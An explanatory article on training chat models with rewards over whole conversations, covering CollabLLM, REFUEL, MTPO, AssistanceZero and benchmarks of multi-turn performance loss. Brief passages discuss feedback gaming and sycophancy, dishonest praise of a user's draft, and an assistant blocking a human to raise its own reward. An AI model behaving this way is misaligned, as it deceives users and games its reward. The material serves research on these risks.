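# Training language models to collaborate over a whole conversation

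## What it means for an assistant to be passive or active

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that write text by predicting it a piece at a time. In the late stages of training, developers score what a model writes and adjust it to write more of what scores well. Usually they score each reply on its own. A newer line of research scores a reply by how the rest of the conversation turns out, hoping the model will learn to find out what a person wants before committing to a guess. This training takes many conversations, and people are slow and expensive to employ, so researchers mostly use simulated users, which are other language models playing the person.

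Suppose a man asks for help with a speech for Saturday and gives no other details. One assistant immediately writes a 600-word best man's speech. When he explains that the speech is for his boss's retirement party, the assistant adapts it but keeps the length and an invented story about a fishing trip. He then mentions that he has only three minutes. The third version is shorter but still includes the fishing story, so he deletes it himself.

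A second assistant asks what the occasion is and how long he has to speak, and adds that one true story about the person would help. He answers in two lines, and the assistant's draft needs a few changes of wording. Both assistants ended up with the same basic facts, but the first had already written a good deal before it got them.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar pair of real conversations, in which the user wants an article about optimism. The model trained on whole conversations asks about tone and suggests adding anecdotes, while the conventionally trained model follows each request as it comes, so the user has to keep correcting it.

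### How assistants learn to answer

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model can write, but it doesn't really answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives such a model the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. A model that has also been through the later stages of training gives his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

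*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of those later stages, and describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors first wrote examples of good replies, and the researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt. The researchers used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote new replies to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each one, and training made high-scoring replies more likely. This last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model being trained is called the policy, because it can be seen as a rule that turns the conversation so far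 into a reply. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without this training.

Three algorithms are very common in this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, has the policy write replies and raises the probability of those that score better than expected, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO and showed that a simple loss computed on preferred and rejected replies can train the policy directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the policy write several replies to one prompt and compares each reply's score with the group's average, so it doesn't need the extra network that PPO normally uses to estimate the expected score.

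None of the three determines what the score should measure. Wu and colleagues also trained with PPO and DPO, but their score took later turns into account (a turn is one user message and the reply to it). The short-sightedness comes from the usual choice of a next-turn reward, which scores a single reply without considering what follows. A contractor who ranks candidate replies to the speech request never sees what the man would have typed next. Almost all the value of asking about the occasion lies in what comes next, so the question is at a disadvantage when ranked against a finished six-hundred-word speech.

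Lambert unintentionally illustrates the point with an example meant to show how RLHF shapes style. He compares a blunt reply and a warm reply to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The warm reply is clearly nicer, but the assistant doesn't ask what the presentation is about in either one.

### The definition and its neighbours

A passive responder answers the request as worded and fills any gaps with its own guesses. An active collaborator works out what the user wants by asking, suggesting or checking when this improves the result.

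The user goal is what the user wants, which the assistant sees only in part and which may differ from the words of the request. An assistant can learn more about it by asking, by offering two openings and letting the man choose, or by stating an assumption where he will notice it. The final condition matters most, and "result" has to include the user's time as well as the quality of the speech. The objective Wu and colleagues write down also counts the user's time alongside task success. Even a polite question fails the condition if its answer would leave the draft unchanged. So nobody can tell from a reply's form whether it is active. One has to estimate how the conversation would have gone with a different reply, which the newer training methods try to compute.

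Active collaboration differs from autonomy, though the two are easy to confuse. An autonomous agent takes a task, works alone with tools for minutes or hours, and returns a finished result. Microsoft's *CollabLLM* article contrasts the two, noting that much current research aims to automate tasks fully, with no user involved. Such an agent can be highly capable and still be passive in the sense used here, if it spends an hour working from a wrong guess about what its user meant.

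The word "proactive" causes a different confusion because people also use it for assistants that contact users unprompted, for example to send a reminder. An active collaborator takes initiative within a conversation the user has started. Whether software should start conversations is a separate question that raises problems of interruption and consent.

The definition also doesn't favour a chatbot that prolongs conversation for its own sake. Extra turns are justified only if they improve the result enough. Wu and colleagues build this into their training score by deducting points for the tokens a user has to read and write. But the score also includes an engagement rating from a judge model (a language model that grades conversations), so their safeguard depends on the deduction being large enough and on the judge not giving high ratings to chatty replies that don't help.

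### Some hard cases

When a user asks who was president in 2006, an active collaborator answers. Asking which country the user has in mind, or why they want to know, would be over-asking, which means asking questions whose answers are not worth the user's effort. This fault is fairly common. When Wu and colleagues simply instructed a model to ask clarifying questions, it sometimes did so when nothing needed clarifying, and Ouyang and colleagues list long hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's remaining flaws. But a question that looks factual can still need clarifying. For example, how much paracetamol is safe to take depends on who is taking it.

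A user who wants a quick draft is a harder case for the definition. He may not know what he wants until he sees something he dislikes, so a rough version now is more useful to him than three questions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, go further and argue that users typically expect provisional answers, though they offer no data of their own to show this. The definition can accommodate this case. If the assistant writes a short draft with "I've assumed a wedding" at the top, it makes a suggestion and checks its assumption at the same time, and the user can correct it in one line. The first assistant in the opening example is passive because it hid its guess inside a complete speech and then never fully abandoned it.

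A user's plan may also rest on a mistake. Suppose the man asks for a fifteen-minute speech, but the invitation he pastes in allows each speaker three minutes. A passive responder writes the fifteen-minute speech, while an active collaborator mentions the limit first, because the man's goal is presumably a speech that he can finish. Checking improves the result here even though the request was clear, so the definition covers more than vague requests. This is also the case where good help is most likely to annoy the user. Models have a record of missing such mistakes, and Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT could fail to notice false premises in its instructions.

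### What guessing costs

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a complete instruction arrives in pieces. The study first circulated in 2025. It won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* page, which also has the code.

The researchers took instructions from existing benchmarks and cut each into "shards" that together carry the same information. In one maths problem, a man buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and sees its value rise by 150%. In the sharded version, the user first says that a friend sold his home and asks about the profit, then gives the price, the repair cost and the rise in value in separate messages. GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It has the whole instruction in its prompt and reveals at most one shard per turn, picking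 the one that best fits the assistant's last reply. Whenever the assistant attempts an answer, a program grades it. The conversation ends when the assistant answers correctly or the shards run out, and the assistant keeps its best score.

The six tasks included writing Python functions, writing database queries and summarizing documents, and each had 90 to 120 instructions. Fifteen models were run ten times on every instruction in each of three conditions: the original instruction in one message, all its shards as a bullet list in one message, and the shards spread over multiple turns. This produced more than 200,000 conversations.

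Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces, and scores fell by an average of 39% relative to the single-message score. GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python functions and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. With the bullet list, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they reply, lost about as much as the others.

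Laban and colleagues then split the loss into a drop in aptitude and a rise in unreliability. Aptitude, the 90th percentile of an instruction's scores over the ten runs, fell by 16% on average. Unreliability, the gap between the 90th and the 10th percentile, rose by 112%. A model's good runs stayed fairly good, but the same instruction might now succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

The paper's explanation is that the model guesses early. It proposes a full solution before it has the facts, fills in missing details with assumptions, and then builds on its own earlier text. The timing of the first attempt varied enough to study on only two tasks, Python and maths, because on the other four the models mostly tried to answer from the first turn. On those two tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the opening fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in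 the final fifth. The paper states that waiting helped every model, but its figures do not fully support this. DeepSeek-R1 scored 66.4 when it first answered in the fourth fifth and 50.2 when it waited for the last. The link between waiting and higher scores is also a correlation, since nobody assigned the models to wait.

Two further results in the same study come closer to an experiment. Successive attempts at an answer grew longer, and even fully correct Python programs from these conversations were 27% longer than correct ones written from a single message, perhaps because old assumptions had stayed in. The researchers also ended some conversations with a message that listed every shard again. GPT-4o scored 76.6 this way over four tasks, compared with 90.9 when it received the same list with no conversation before it, so the earlier exchange itself evidently lowered the score. When the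 system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) mentioned that the user might leave things out and that the model could ask, GPT-4o's average rose by about one point.

### Newer models and a disputed cause

The loss has persisted in later models, probably in a milder form. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Liu and colleagues found a larger drop. Over four of the six tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged about 91 with complete instructions and 48.5 with sharded ones, and DeepSeek V3.2 in reasoning mode dropped from 94.7 to 60.8.

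*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses all six tasks and reports gaps, on a scale from 0 to 1, of .137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and .164 for Grok 4.5, rising to .224 for a small open model. These gaps are not directly comparable with Laban and colleagues' original figures, which credit the best attempt, because Li and colleagues grade only the final reply.

Related benchmarks mostly agree. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which lets models look up documents, found all ten models less reliable when questions came in pieces, including one whose average score barely changed. *TurnWise* (2026) found that GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns than in its own single-turn setting. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on second follow-ups, though that test does not split instructions and, according to the paper,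 cannot isolate the cause. The speech model GPT-4o Realtime is an exception. In *SCB* (2026), it did better with sharded questions (76.6%) than with the originals (70.0%), though it did best with all the shards in a single message (81.6%).

Researchers disagree more about the cause. Liu and colleagues object that early guessing is a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasion, and that the simulated users are unnaturally lazy because they let wrong assumptions pass. The second objection is partly right. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator rarely corrected the assistant, and a real person who asked for a retirement speech would object to a wedding toast. But the simulator also provides an unusual amount of help. It reveals a new fact at each turn whether or not the assistant asks, and has supplied everything by the end, whereas a real user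 may never mention the three-minute limit. The benchmark therefore measures how much performance drops when an assistant guesses early and fails to recover, but does little to show how much a good question would help. Laban and colleagues think they have underestimated the real loss. They may be right, but the missing corrections inflate the measured loss while the volunteered facts reduce it, and only tests with people can show which effect is larger.

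Li and colleagues tested the early-guessing explanation by taking finished conversations, replacing every assistant message before the last with the single word "Acknowledged", and having the model write its final reply again. Scores rose by .027 on average, which is small beside the gaps of .137 to .224. On tasks with a right or wrong outcome, though, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by .223 on tasks that required API calls and fell by .133 on Python tasks, where the earlier drafts presumably contained useful work. The model's own guesses are therefore one cause among several, and having the facts scattered over many messages seems to be another. An assistant that learned only to withhold early answers would lose some good drafts along with the bad ones.

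Liu and colleagues also claim that neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap, because vague users leave out needed information. That looks too strong for this benchmark, where all the information has arrived by the last turn. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, closed most of the gap by training. They worked with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, all of which lost at least 31% on sharded maths problems. They first fine-tuned each model on examples that defer or ask while facts are missing. On its own, this step made the models put off answering too often. They then trained each model's final answer after a conversation to match the word-by-word predictions it made itself when given all the shards in one prompt. The procedure recovered 75 to 100% of the loss on maths. The models seem to have already had the skill but not learned to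 use it in conversation. However, the training conversations had the same artificial structure as the test.

### Satisfaction, benefit and honesty

Training a model to look further ahead brings two risks, and understanding them requires separating user satisfaction, user benefit and the assistant's honesty. The first risk is that training for the outcome may lower user satisfaction, because questions and corrections take effort and can be unwelcome. The man who asked for a fifteen-minute speech may prefer an assistant that writes it, even if one that challenges his plan would serve him better. A developer who watches the ratings may then train the useful behaviour away again. The second risk arises when the training score depends on how users react. A policy can then raise its score by influencing the user instead of doing the task better. This is called feedback gaming, and its most familiar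 form is sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests). Dishonesty can also benefit the user. If the assistant calls a dull draft brilliant, the man may relax and speak better on Saturday. That would look like a success in a satisfaction survey, and perhaps in a recording of the speech, but neither would show that the compliment was false.

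## Rewarding a whole conversation instead of a single reply

Researchers trained dialogue systems on the outcome of a whole conversation before large language models existed. Each system did a narrow job, such as booking a hotel or finding a film. These jobs end in a clear success or failure, so researchers could let the system talk to a simulated user and reward it at the end.

*Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* (Dhingra, Li and colleagues, 2016) introduces one such system, KB-InfoBot, which helps people find a film when they remember only some of the details. At the start of each training conversation, the simulator picks a target film, which the program cannot see. On every turn, the program either asks about one attribute, such as the director or the genre, or ends the conversation with a ranked list of five films.

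The reward depends on the target's rank in that list. At rank r out of R = 5, the program earns max(0, 2(1 − (r − 1)/R)) points, which is 2 for first place, 1.6 for second and 0.4 for fifth. It loses 0.1 points for every turn, and 1 point if the target is missing from the list. A conversation that runs past ten turns counts as a failure.

Suppose one version of the program asks questions before presenting its list, takes six turns in total, and ranks the target first. It scores 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. Another version guesses after two turns and ranks the target fourth, which scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The longer conversation scores higher, but a program that chose each reply by its immediate score would still guess early, because presenting the list adds 0.8 at once, while asking another question subtracts 0.1.

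Which conversation scores higher depends on the size of the turn penalty. Moving the target up one place in the ranking adds 0.4 to the score, which outweighs the penalty for three extra questions. If the penalty were 0.5 per turn instead, the conversation with questions would score −1 and the one that guesses would score −0.2.

With simulated users and a database of 428 films, a version that learned when to ask and when to answer found the right film in 80% of conversations and took 3.4 turns on average. A hand-written strategy found it in 76% and took 3.9 turns. Dhingra and colleagues then collected 433 conversations with people from their own institutions. The trained version succeeded 74% of the time, about as often as the hand-written one but in fewer turns. Another version, which also learned to interpret the user's words, succeeded most often with the simulator (83%) but did poorly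 with people, who used words outside the simulator's small vocabulary.

Scoring each turn can still encourage a system to work towards the goal of the whole conversation. Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, compared two rewards for a system that handled requests in up to three domains per conversation. One reward depended only on success at the end, less a small penalty per turn. The other gave points on each turn when the system asked for something new, offered a suitable item or answered the user's questions correctly. Both raised the success rate from 58% to over 70%. The turn-level reward did better (73.0% against 71.6%) when the simulator learned alongside the system, and the two performed about equally when only the system learned. The turn-level reward worked because the designers already knew which moves lead to a successful booking.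 Nobody can list such moves for open conversation, and even this reward gives points for every new question, whether or not the answer matters.

The neural chatbots of that period were not built to produce a result that could be checked, such as a booking. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a Stanford dissertation, lists several of their faults, including that developers usually optimised them on single turns, which left them unable to handle the long-term success of a conversation. Today's assistants face the same difficulty with a much wider range of requests.

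### The general problem

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) formulates the problem for chat assistants. The user sends a message x₁ and the assistant replies with y₁. The user then sends x₂, which depends on everything so far, and this continues for H turns. The state at turn h is the transcript so far, s_h = (x₁, y₁, …, x_h). The assistant's action is its reply y_h, and the policy π gives the probability of each possible reply in each state.

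After each reply, the user's next message produces the next state, much as physics does when engineers train a robot. This step is random because users can answer the same question differently. The reward r arrives only after the last turn and applies to the whole transcript.

This statement leaves the user's goal implicit. Let θ be that goal. The user's messages depend on θ, and ideally the reward does too, but the assistant sees only the transcript. It therefore has to infer θ from earlier messages, and asking a good question gives it more evidence.

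The central quantity is Q(s_h, y_h), the average final reward when the assistant gives reply y_h in state s_h and then follows its policy until the conversation ends. Q measures how well conversations go after a reply, unlike a next-turn reward, which measures how good the reply looks by itself.

The two rewards can rank the same replies differently, as the speech example shows with some invented numbers. There is a 60% chance that the man means a wedding and a 40% chance that he means a retirement party. A speech for the right occasion scores 1, and each extra turn subtracts 0.1. If the assistant wrongly guesses a wedding, the repaired speech scores only 0.7 because parts of the old one remain, and the extra turn lowers that to 0.6. Guessing therefore gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 on average, while asking first always gives 0.9.

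Judged alone, however, the wedding speech is worth 0.6 and the question is worth nothing, so a next-turn reward favours the guess. If the chance of a wedding were 90%, guessing would be worth 0.96 over the whole conversation and would be the right choice under either reward. With these numbers, guessing and asking are worth the same over the whole conversation when the chance of a wedding is 75%.

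More careful raters would not solve this, because they still would not see the rest of the conversation. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Lang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a seller who opens with a steep price. That price looks like a mistake by itself but may be part of a sound plan.

### Working out which reply earned the score

Moving the reward to the end of a conversation makes it harder to tell what caused a good result, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. If a five-turn conversation goes well, the cause may be the question in turn one, the draft in turn three, or a user who happened to explain himself clearly.

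Dhingra and colleagues used the simplest solution, an algorithm called REINFORCE. It compares a conversation's total reward with the average for the batch, then makes every action in the conversation more likely if the total is above average and less likely if it is below. A useless question in a successful conversation is therefore reinforced as much as a useful one. These errors average out slowly, over many conversations. The version of KB-InfoBot that learned everything at once almost always failed from a random start, because the reward did not distinguish bad questions from bad search results. The researchers had to train it to imitate the hand-written rules first.

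Shani and colleagues replace scores with comparisons between whole conversations. The current policy completes two conversations from the same prompt, and a preference model, trained in advance on labelled pairs, estimates the probability that one is better than the other. A separate value model learns to predict this result from any point in the conversation. If it gives a conversation a 50% chance of being preferred before a reply, and the estimate based on what follows is 65%, the reply gets a credit of 0.15. Training makes replies with positive credit more likely and penalises the policy for drifting far from the starting model.

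The policy always competes against itself, so its opponent improves as it does. The aim is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Ordinary RLHF instead fits a single score to the comparisons, which fails when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shani and colleagues prove that their method, MTPO, approaches the equilibrium in an idealised setting where each state can have its own entry in a table. They use a simplified version of MTPO for language models.

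The test of MTPO used a teacher program and a simulated student whose preferred way of learning the teacher has to discover. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, compared 1,000 conversations for each pair of methods. When the policy had 770 million parameters, Gemini Ultra chose the best MTPO variant over training on single-turn ratings about 72% of the time, and over multi-turn RLHF, which fits a score to whole conversations, about 71% of the time. Multi-turn RLHF beat the single-turn method in only 55% of comparisons at this size, but in 82% with 3 billion parameters.

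One of the losing methods did look ahead, by continuing the conversation after each of two candidate replies and comparing the endings. It still lost to the best MTPO variant by 63 to 37, according to a smaller judge model. The researchers suspect that such estimates become outdated as the policy changes during training, because they describe how an older version would have continued the conversation.

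Although the paper's title mentions "human feedback", a language model supplied all the preferences in the teaching test. In a second test, the program sells cars and the reward is the sale price. When both methods learned from preference data, MTPO reached an average reward of 58.6, against 53.2 for multi-turn RLHF. The method therefore also works when a higher reward is worse for the other person in the conversation, which matters for the later discussion of honesty.

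Old data also causes trouble at the start of a conversation. Developers commonly take recorded conversations and train only the last reply. The model learns to continue from replies that another model wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch covariate shift, and their method, REFUEL, removes it by generating new conversations in each round of training:

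1. The current policy talks with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn h, writes a reply, and carries on to the end.
2. The program rewinds to turn h, where the policy writes a second reply and finishes the conversation again.
3. A reward model scores both complete conversations.
4. Training changes the relative probability of the two replies to match the difference in score.

Both conversations are identical up to turn h, so any difference in score must come from the reply at that turn or from what followed. This difference is an unbiased estimate of the difference in Q, so it is right on average but can be far off in a single case. In the speech example, asking scores 0.9, while guessing scores 1 if the man wants a wedding speech and 0.6 if he doesn't. In a single comparison, guessing therefore scores either 0.1 higher or 0.3 lower than asking, and over many comparisons it scores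 0.06 lower on average. CollabLLM's multiturn-aware reward, the subject of the next section, reduces this noise by averaging over several continuations.

The update itself is a regression. If y and y′ are the two replies, r and r′ their final scores, π_t the current policy and η a step size, training looks for a new policy π that brings

(1/η) [ln(π(y)/π_t(y)) − ln(π(y′)/π_t(y′))]

as close as possible to r − r′, measured by squared error. With η = 1 and a difference of 0.3, the target is to multiply the odds of asking rather than guessing by e^0.3, or about 1.35. Unlike MTPO, this needs no value model, which saves a good deal of memory when the networks have billions of parameters.

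Gao and colleagues used REFUEL to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on conversations of up to five turns, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model simulating the user. After two rounds of training, the model won an average of 56.6% of comparisons with the original, as judged by GPT-4. The 70-billion-parameter model averaged 61.2% over all five turns, but the trained model did better at turns four and five, where the abstract's claim that it outperforms the larger model on long dialogues is true.

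REFUEL improves on REBEL, an earlier method with the same kind of update, by training on the policy's own conversations and by looking ahead from any turn. The two changes seem to contribute about equally. Training REBEL on only the last reply of recorded conversations gave an average win rate of 51.5%, and either change alone raised this to 54.2%. However, REBEL without either change had a higher win rate than REFUEL on the opening reply, at 60.0% compared with 55.2%. One would expect roughly this trade-off from training on the whole conversation, with a less impressive opening and better later turns.

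In another test, the researchers fixed all of the user's messages in advance, so the model's replies could not affect what the user said next. REFUEL still won 79.6% of comparisons on one dataset, against 73.4% for the runner-up. Since it could not draw extra information out of this user, some of its benefit must come from building better on its own earlier replies.

Gao and colleagues also prove that REFUEL can match any policy whose conversations the training data covers, provided the regression is accurate. The coverage condition is restrictive because a model that never asks questions never generates a conversation in which asking helps, so training cannot reinforce asking.

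In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight environments with simulated users, including a travel-booking task and a game of guessing what the user is thinking of. They trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO, generating eight conversations of up to 16 turns for each task. Models that had first imitated conversations by GPT-4o kept improving, while those that started without examples soon levelled off. Dhingra and colleagues had needed their imitation phase for a similar reason nine years earlier.

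These environments award points whenever the policy makes progress, so the researchers could try different ways of assigning credit to replies. When each reply received only its own points, training collapsed. In the guessing game, for example, a question earns zero points even if it rules out many possibilities. The best results came from giving every reply in a conversation equal credit and discounting points earned later. With a discount of 0.9 per turn, a success worth 1 point counts as 0.81 on the third turn and 0.59 on the sixth. A plain sum would count both as 1 point, so the policy would gain nothing by succeeding sooner.

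For the larger model, discounting raised the average score from 0.508 to 0.565. More elaborate ways of dividing credit between turns scored 0.534 and 0.554, slightly below the 0.565 reached without dividing it. Qian and colleagues explain that simple formulas cannot distinguish a useful question from an irrelevant one when both earn zero. One of the formulas gives more credit to turns just before a success, although the decisive question may have come much earlier.

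The smaller model's headline average rose from 0.293 to 0.527, above GPT-4o's 0.445, but nearly three-quarters of that gain came from travel booking, which was part of the training and supplies 471 of the 1,010 test cases. Scores changed much less in the three environments that the researchers held out of training. They rose from 0.49 to 0.61 in the guessing game and from 1.74 to 1.81 in a test of clarifying questions, and barely changed in a search task.

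Qian and colleagues also tested the trained models with people in two of the games. Both models did better with people than with GPT-4o as the user. People treated the game as a joint effort and gave more generous hints. This comparison changes the user but not the model, so it doesn't show how much the training helped.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec's 2026 method, described in the previous section, avoids the credit problem because it trains the final answer on word-by-word targets and needs no score for the conversation. But it requires a complete instruction that the trainer can split into pieces, and it improves the final answer more than the choice of earlier questions.

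### Sharing a goal that the assistant cannot see

Assistance games treat the user as a second player with a goal, whereas scoring a transcript with a judge or reward model treats the user only as the source of the next message. According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), the idea appeared in 2014 as "hidden-goal MDPs" and in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues made it work on a much larger problem than before.

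In an assistance game, a human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and assistant's actions, and θ is the goal. The human knows θ and acts on it. The assistant starts with only a probability for each possible goal and has to infer θ from the history. Both try to maximise the expected sum of rewards over the whole interaction, with later rewards usually discounted. KB-InfoBot nearly fits this description, since its reward depended on a film that only the simulated user knew.

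A question or a cautious first step is useful in this setting because it reduces uncertainty about θ. Misleading the human earns no reward by itself, because the reward depends on the actual goal, not on the human's approval. Laidlaw and colleagues present both points as advantages over RLHF.

For a fixed model of the human, the assistant's problem is computationally hard because it has to plan under uncertainty about everything the human might want. Earlier studies used fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues used house-building in the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with more than 10^400 possible goals. The human sees a blueprint of the house, but the assistant doesn't. Each correct block adds one point and each wrong block subtracts one, whoever places it.

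PPO, the standard algorithm from the previous section, failed here. Early in training most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might then gain by keeping the human from building.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can calculate the result of a move from the rules, but here the result depends on a hidden goal and on what the human does, so the network also learns to predict which block belongs at each position and the human's next action. The search uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions, averages the reward over the goals that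 still seem possible, and picks a promising action. The network then learns from the completed games, and the process repeats.

With a simulated human, the assistant built about 27% of the house. The human needed 158 actions instead of 200, and the pair completed 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the human alone. The researchers then had real people build the same house alone and with three assistants, including a version of AssistanceZero trained with a more realistic human model. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections, removing the other misplaced blocks after a player removed one or two.

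This is good evidence that the approach can work with people, though the game involved no conversation. The study had no RLHF baseline because the researchers found RLHF hard to apply in Minecraft. They only sketch a plan for language models, in which chat messages are the actions, written task descriptions are the goals, another language model plays the user, and a judge model decides whether the assistant completed the task. This would be much like the conversation-level training described above, with the judge given the user's goal.

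The model depends on some strong assumptions about users. The first is that their behaviour is predictable enough to serve as evidence. Simulated humans that only maximised the reward finished 96% or more of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Laidlaw and colleagues got closer to real behaviour by combining planning with imitation of five people over 18 sessions. In conversation, the same problem could lead the assistant to misread silence. If the simulated user objects to every mistake, the assistant will learn to treat silence as approval, but the man with the speech may have said nothing because he gave up and deleted the fishing story himself.

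The model also assumes that the user has a definite goal from the start, knows what it is, and keeps it throughout. It fits poorly when the user needs to see a draft before he can say what he wants, or changes his mind halfway. Finally, the user and the assistant share one reward, so whoever writes down θ has to decide what counts as the user's interest. For the man who asks for fifteen minutes when the invitation allows three, θ could be the long speech he requested or a speech he will be able to finish, and the assistant would learn to serve whichever one was written down.

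## CollabLLM and training on simulated future turns

In CollabLLM, Wu and colleagues show a written goal to a simulated user but not to the assistant. The goal is a finished piece of work, such as an article, a program that passes its tests or the answer to a maths problem. They score each of the assistant's replies by simulating how the conversation would continue. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

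### Calculating the reward

The multiturn-aware reward (MR) for a reply is the average conversation-level reward over the conversations that could follow it. Write s for the transcript up to the user's latest message, y for the reply, f for the future turns and θ for the user's goal. Then

MR(y | s, θ) = E_f [R*(s, y, f | θ)]

where E_f means the average over possible futures. This is close to the Q of the previous section, except that the scoring program knows the goal. The conversation-level reward R* is the sum of three terms:

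R* ≈ S − min(λN, 1) + J

S is the task score. A program extracts the final answer from the conversation and compares it with the reference solution. For articles, the score is BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. For code, it is the pass rate on tests, and for maths, a judge model decides whether the answer is correct.

N is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and λ is the penalty per token. The total penalty cannot exceed 1, which keeps a long conversation from outweighing the other terms. J is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging and interactive the conversation is.

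For code and maths, λ is 0.0005, so 1,000 tokens incur a penalty of half a point and the penalty reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens. For documents, whose length varies more, λ is 0.0001 and the penalty reaches its maximum at 10,000 tokens. The 2,000-token limit looks low. In the maths tests, even the most concise model averaged 2,370 tokens per conversation, and after 2,000 tokens, asking another question adds no penalty. This may matter less in training, which uses shorter stretches of conversation.

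A conversation can continue in too many ways to list, so the method samples a few continuations of each candidate reply. GPT-4o-mini writes the user's next message, the assistant answers, and the exchange continues for up to w further turns. Wu and colleagues set this window to w = 2 and average over three continuations. In the document task, each continuation cost less than half a cent in fees for the simulated user and took about 16 seconds of the assistant's computing time. Increasing the window to w = 3 raised the fees by more than half.

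GPT-4o-mini plays the simulated user. Its prompt contains the goal and asks for occasional mistakes, personal preferences and gaps in knowledge. Before each message, it summarises the assistant's current answer and writes down what the user is thinking. It ends the conversation when the goal is met or the assistant seems unable to help. The prompt also tells it to save effort by being vague at first, and to let the assistant ask for clarification. This gives questions a built-in advantage, because the simulated user has the missing facts and is set up to be asked for them.

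The example of the man with the Saturday speech shows how the calculation works, using invented numbers. Suppose his goal is a three-minute retirement speech, λ is 0.0005, and the assistant is choosing between writing a wedding speech and asking about the occasion.

| Reply | Continuation | Task score S | Tokens N | Penalty | Judge J | R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding speech | 1 | 0.5 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
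| Wedding speech | 2 | 0.6 | 1,400 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Wedding speech | 3 | 0.4 | 1,600 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Question | 1 | 0.8 | 600 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Question | 2 | 0.7 | 800 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Question | 3 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The wedding speech has an MR of 0.2 and the question an MR of 1.0, so training makes the question more likely. In the third continuation of the question, the man answers only that he wants "something warm", and the assistant guesses wrong. The resulting speech is the worst of the six, but this continuation scores higher than any that began with the wedding speech because the exchange was short and the judge rated it highly.

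The question scores 0.8 higher on average. About 0.43 of that comes from the judge, 0.30 from the shorter conversation and only 0.07 from a better speech. Other numbers would give a different split, but the formula allows a reply to win without improving the result.

### From scores to a trained model

CollabLLM first uses the scores to build a set of example conversations. GPT-4o plays the assistant and writes several candidate replies to the user's message, and the program ranks them by MR. It adds the best reply to the transcript, along with the next turn from that reply's simulated future, and repeats this until the conversation ends. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate the best replies. Pairs of higher-ranked and lower-ranked replies become training data for DPO.

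For each of the three tasks, Wu and colleagues built 500 conversations of about five turns. On the maths task, the preferred replies averaged an MR of 0.863, against 0.547 for the rejected ones. The difference was much smaller on the document task, at 0.312 against 0.246.

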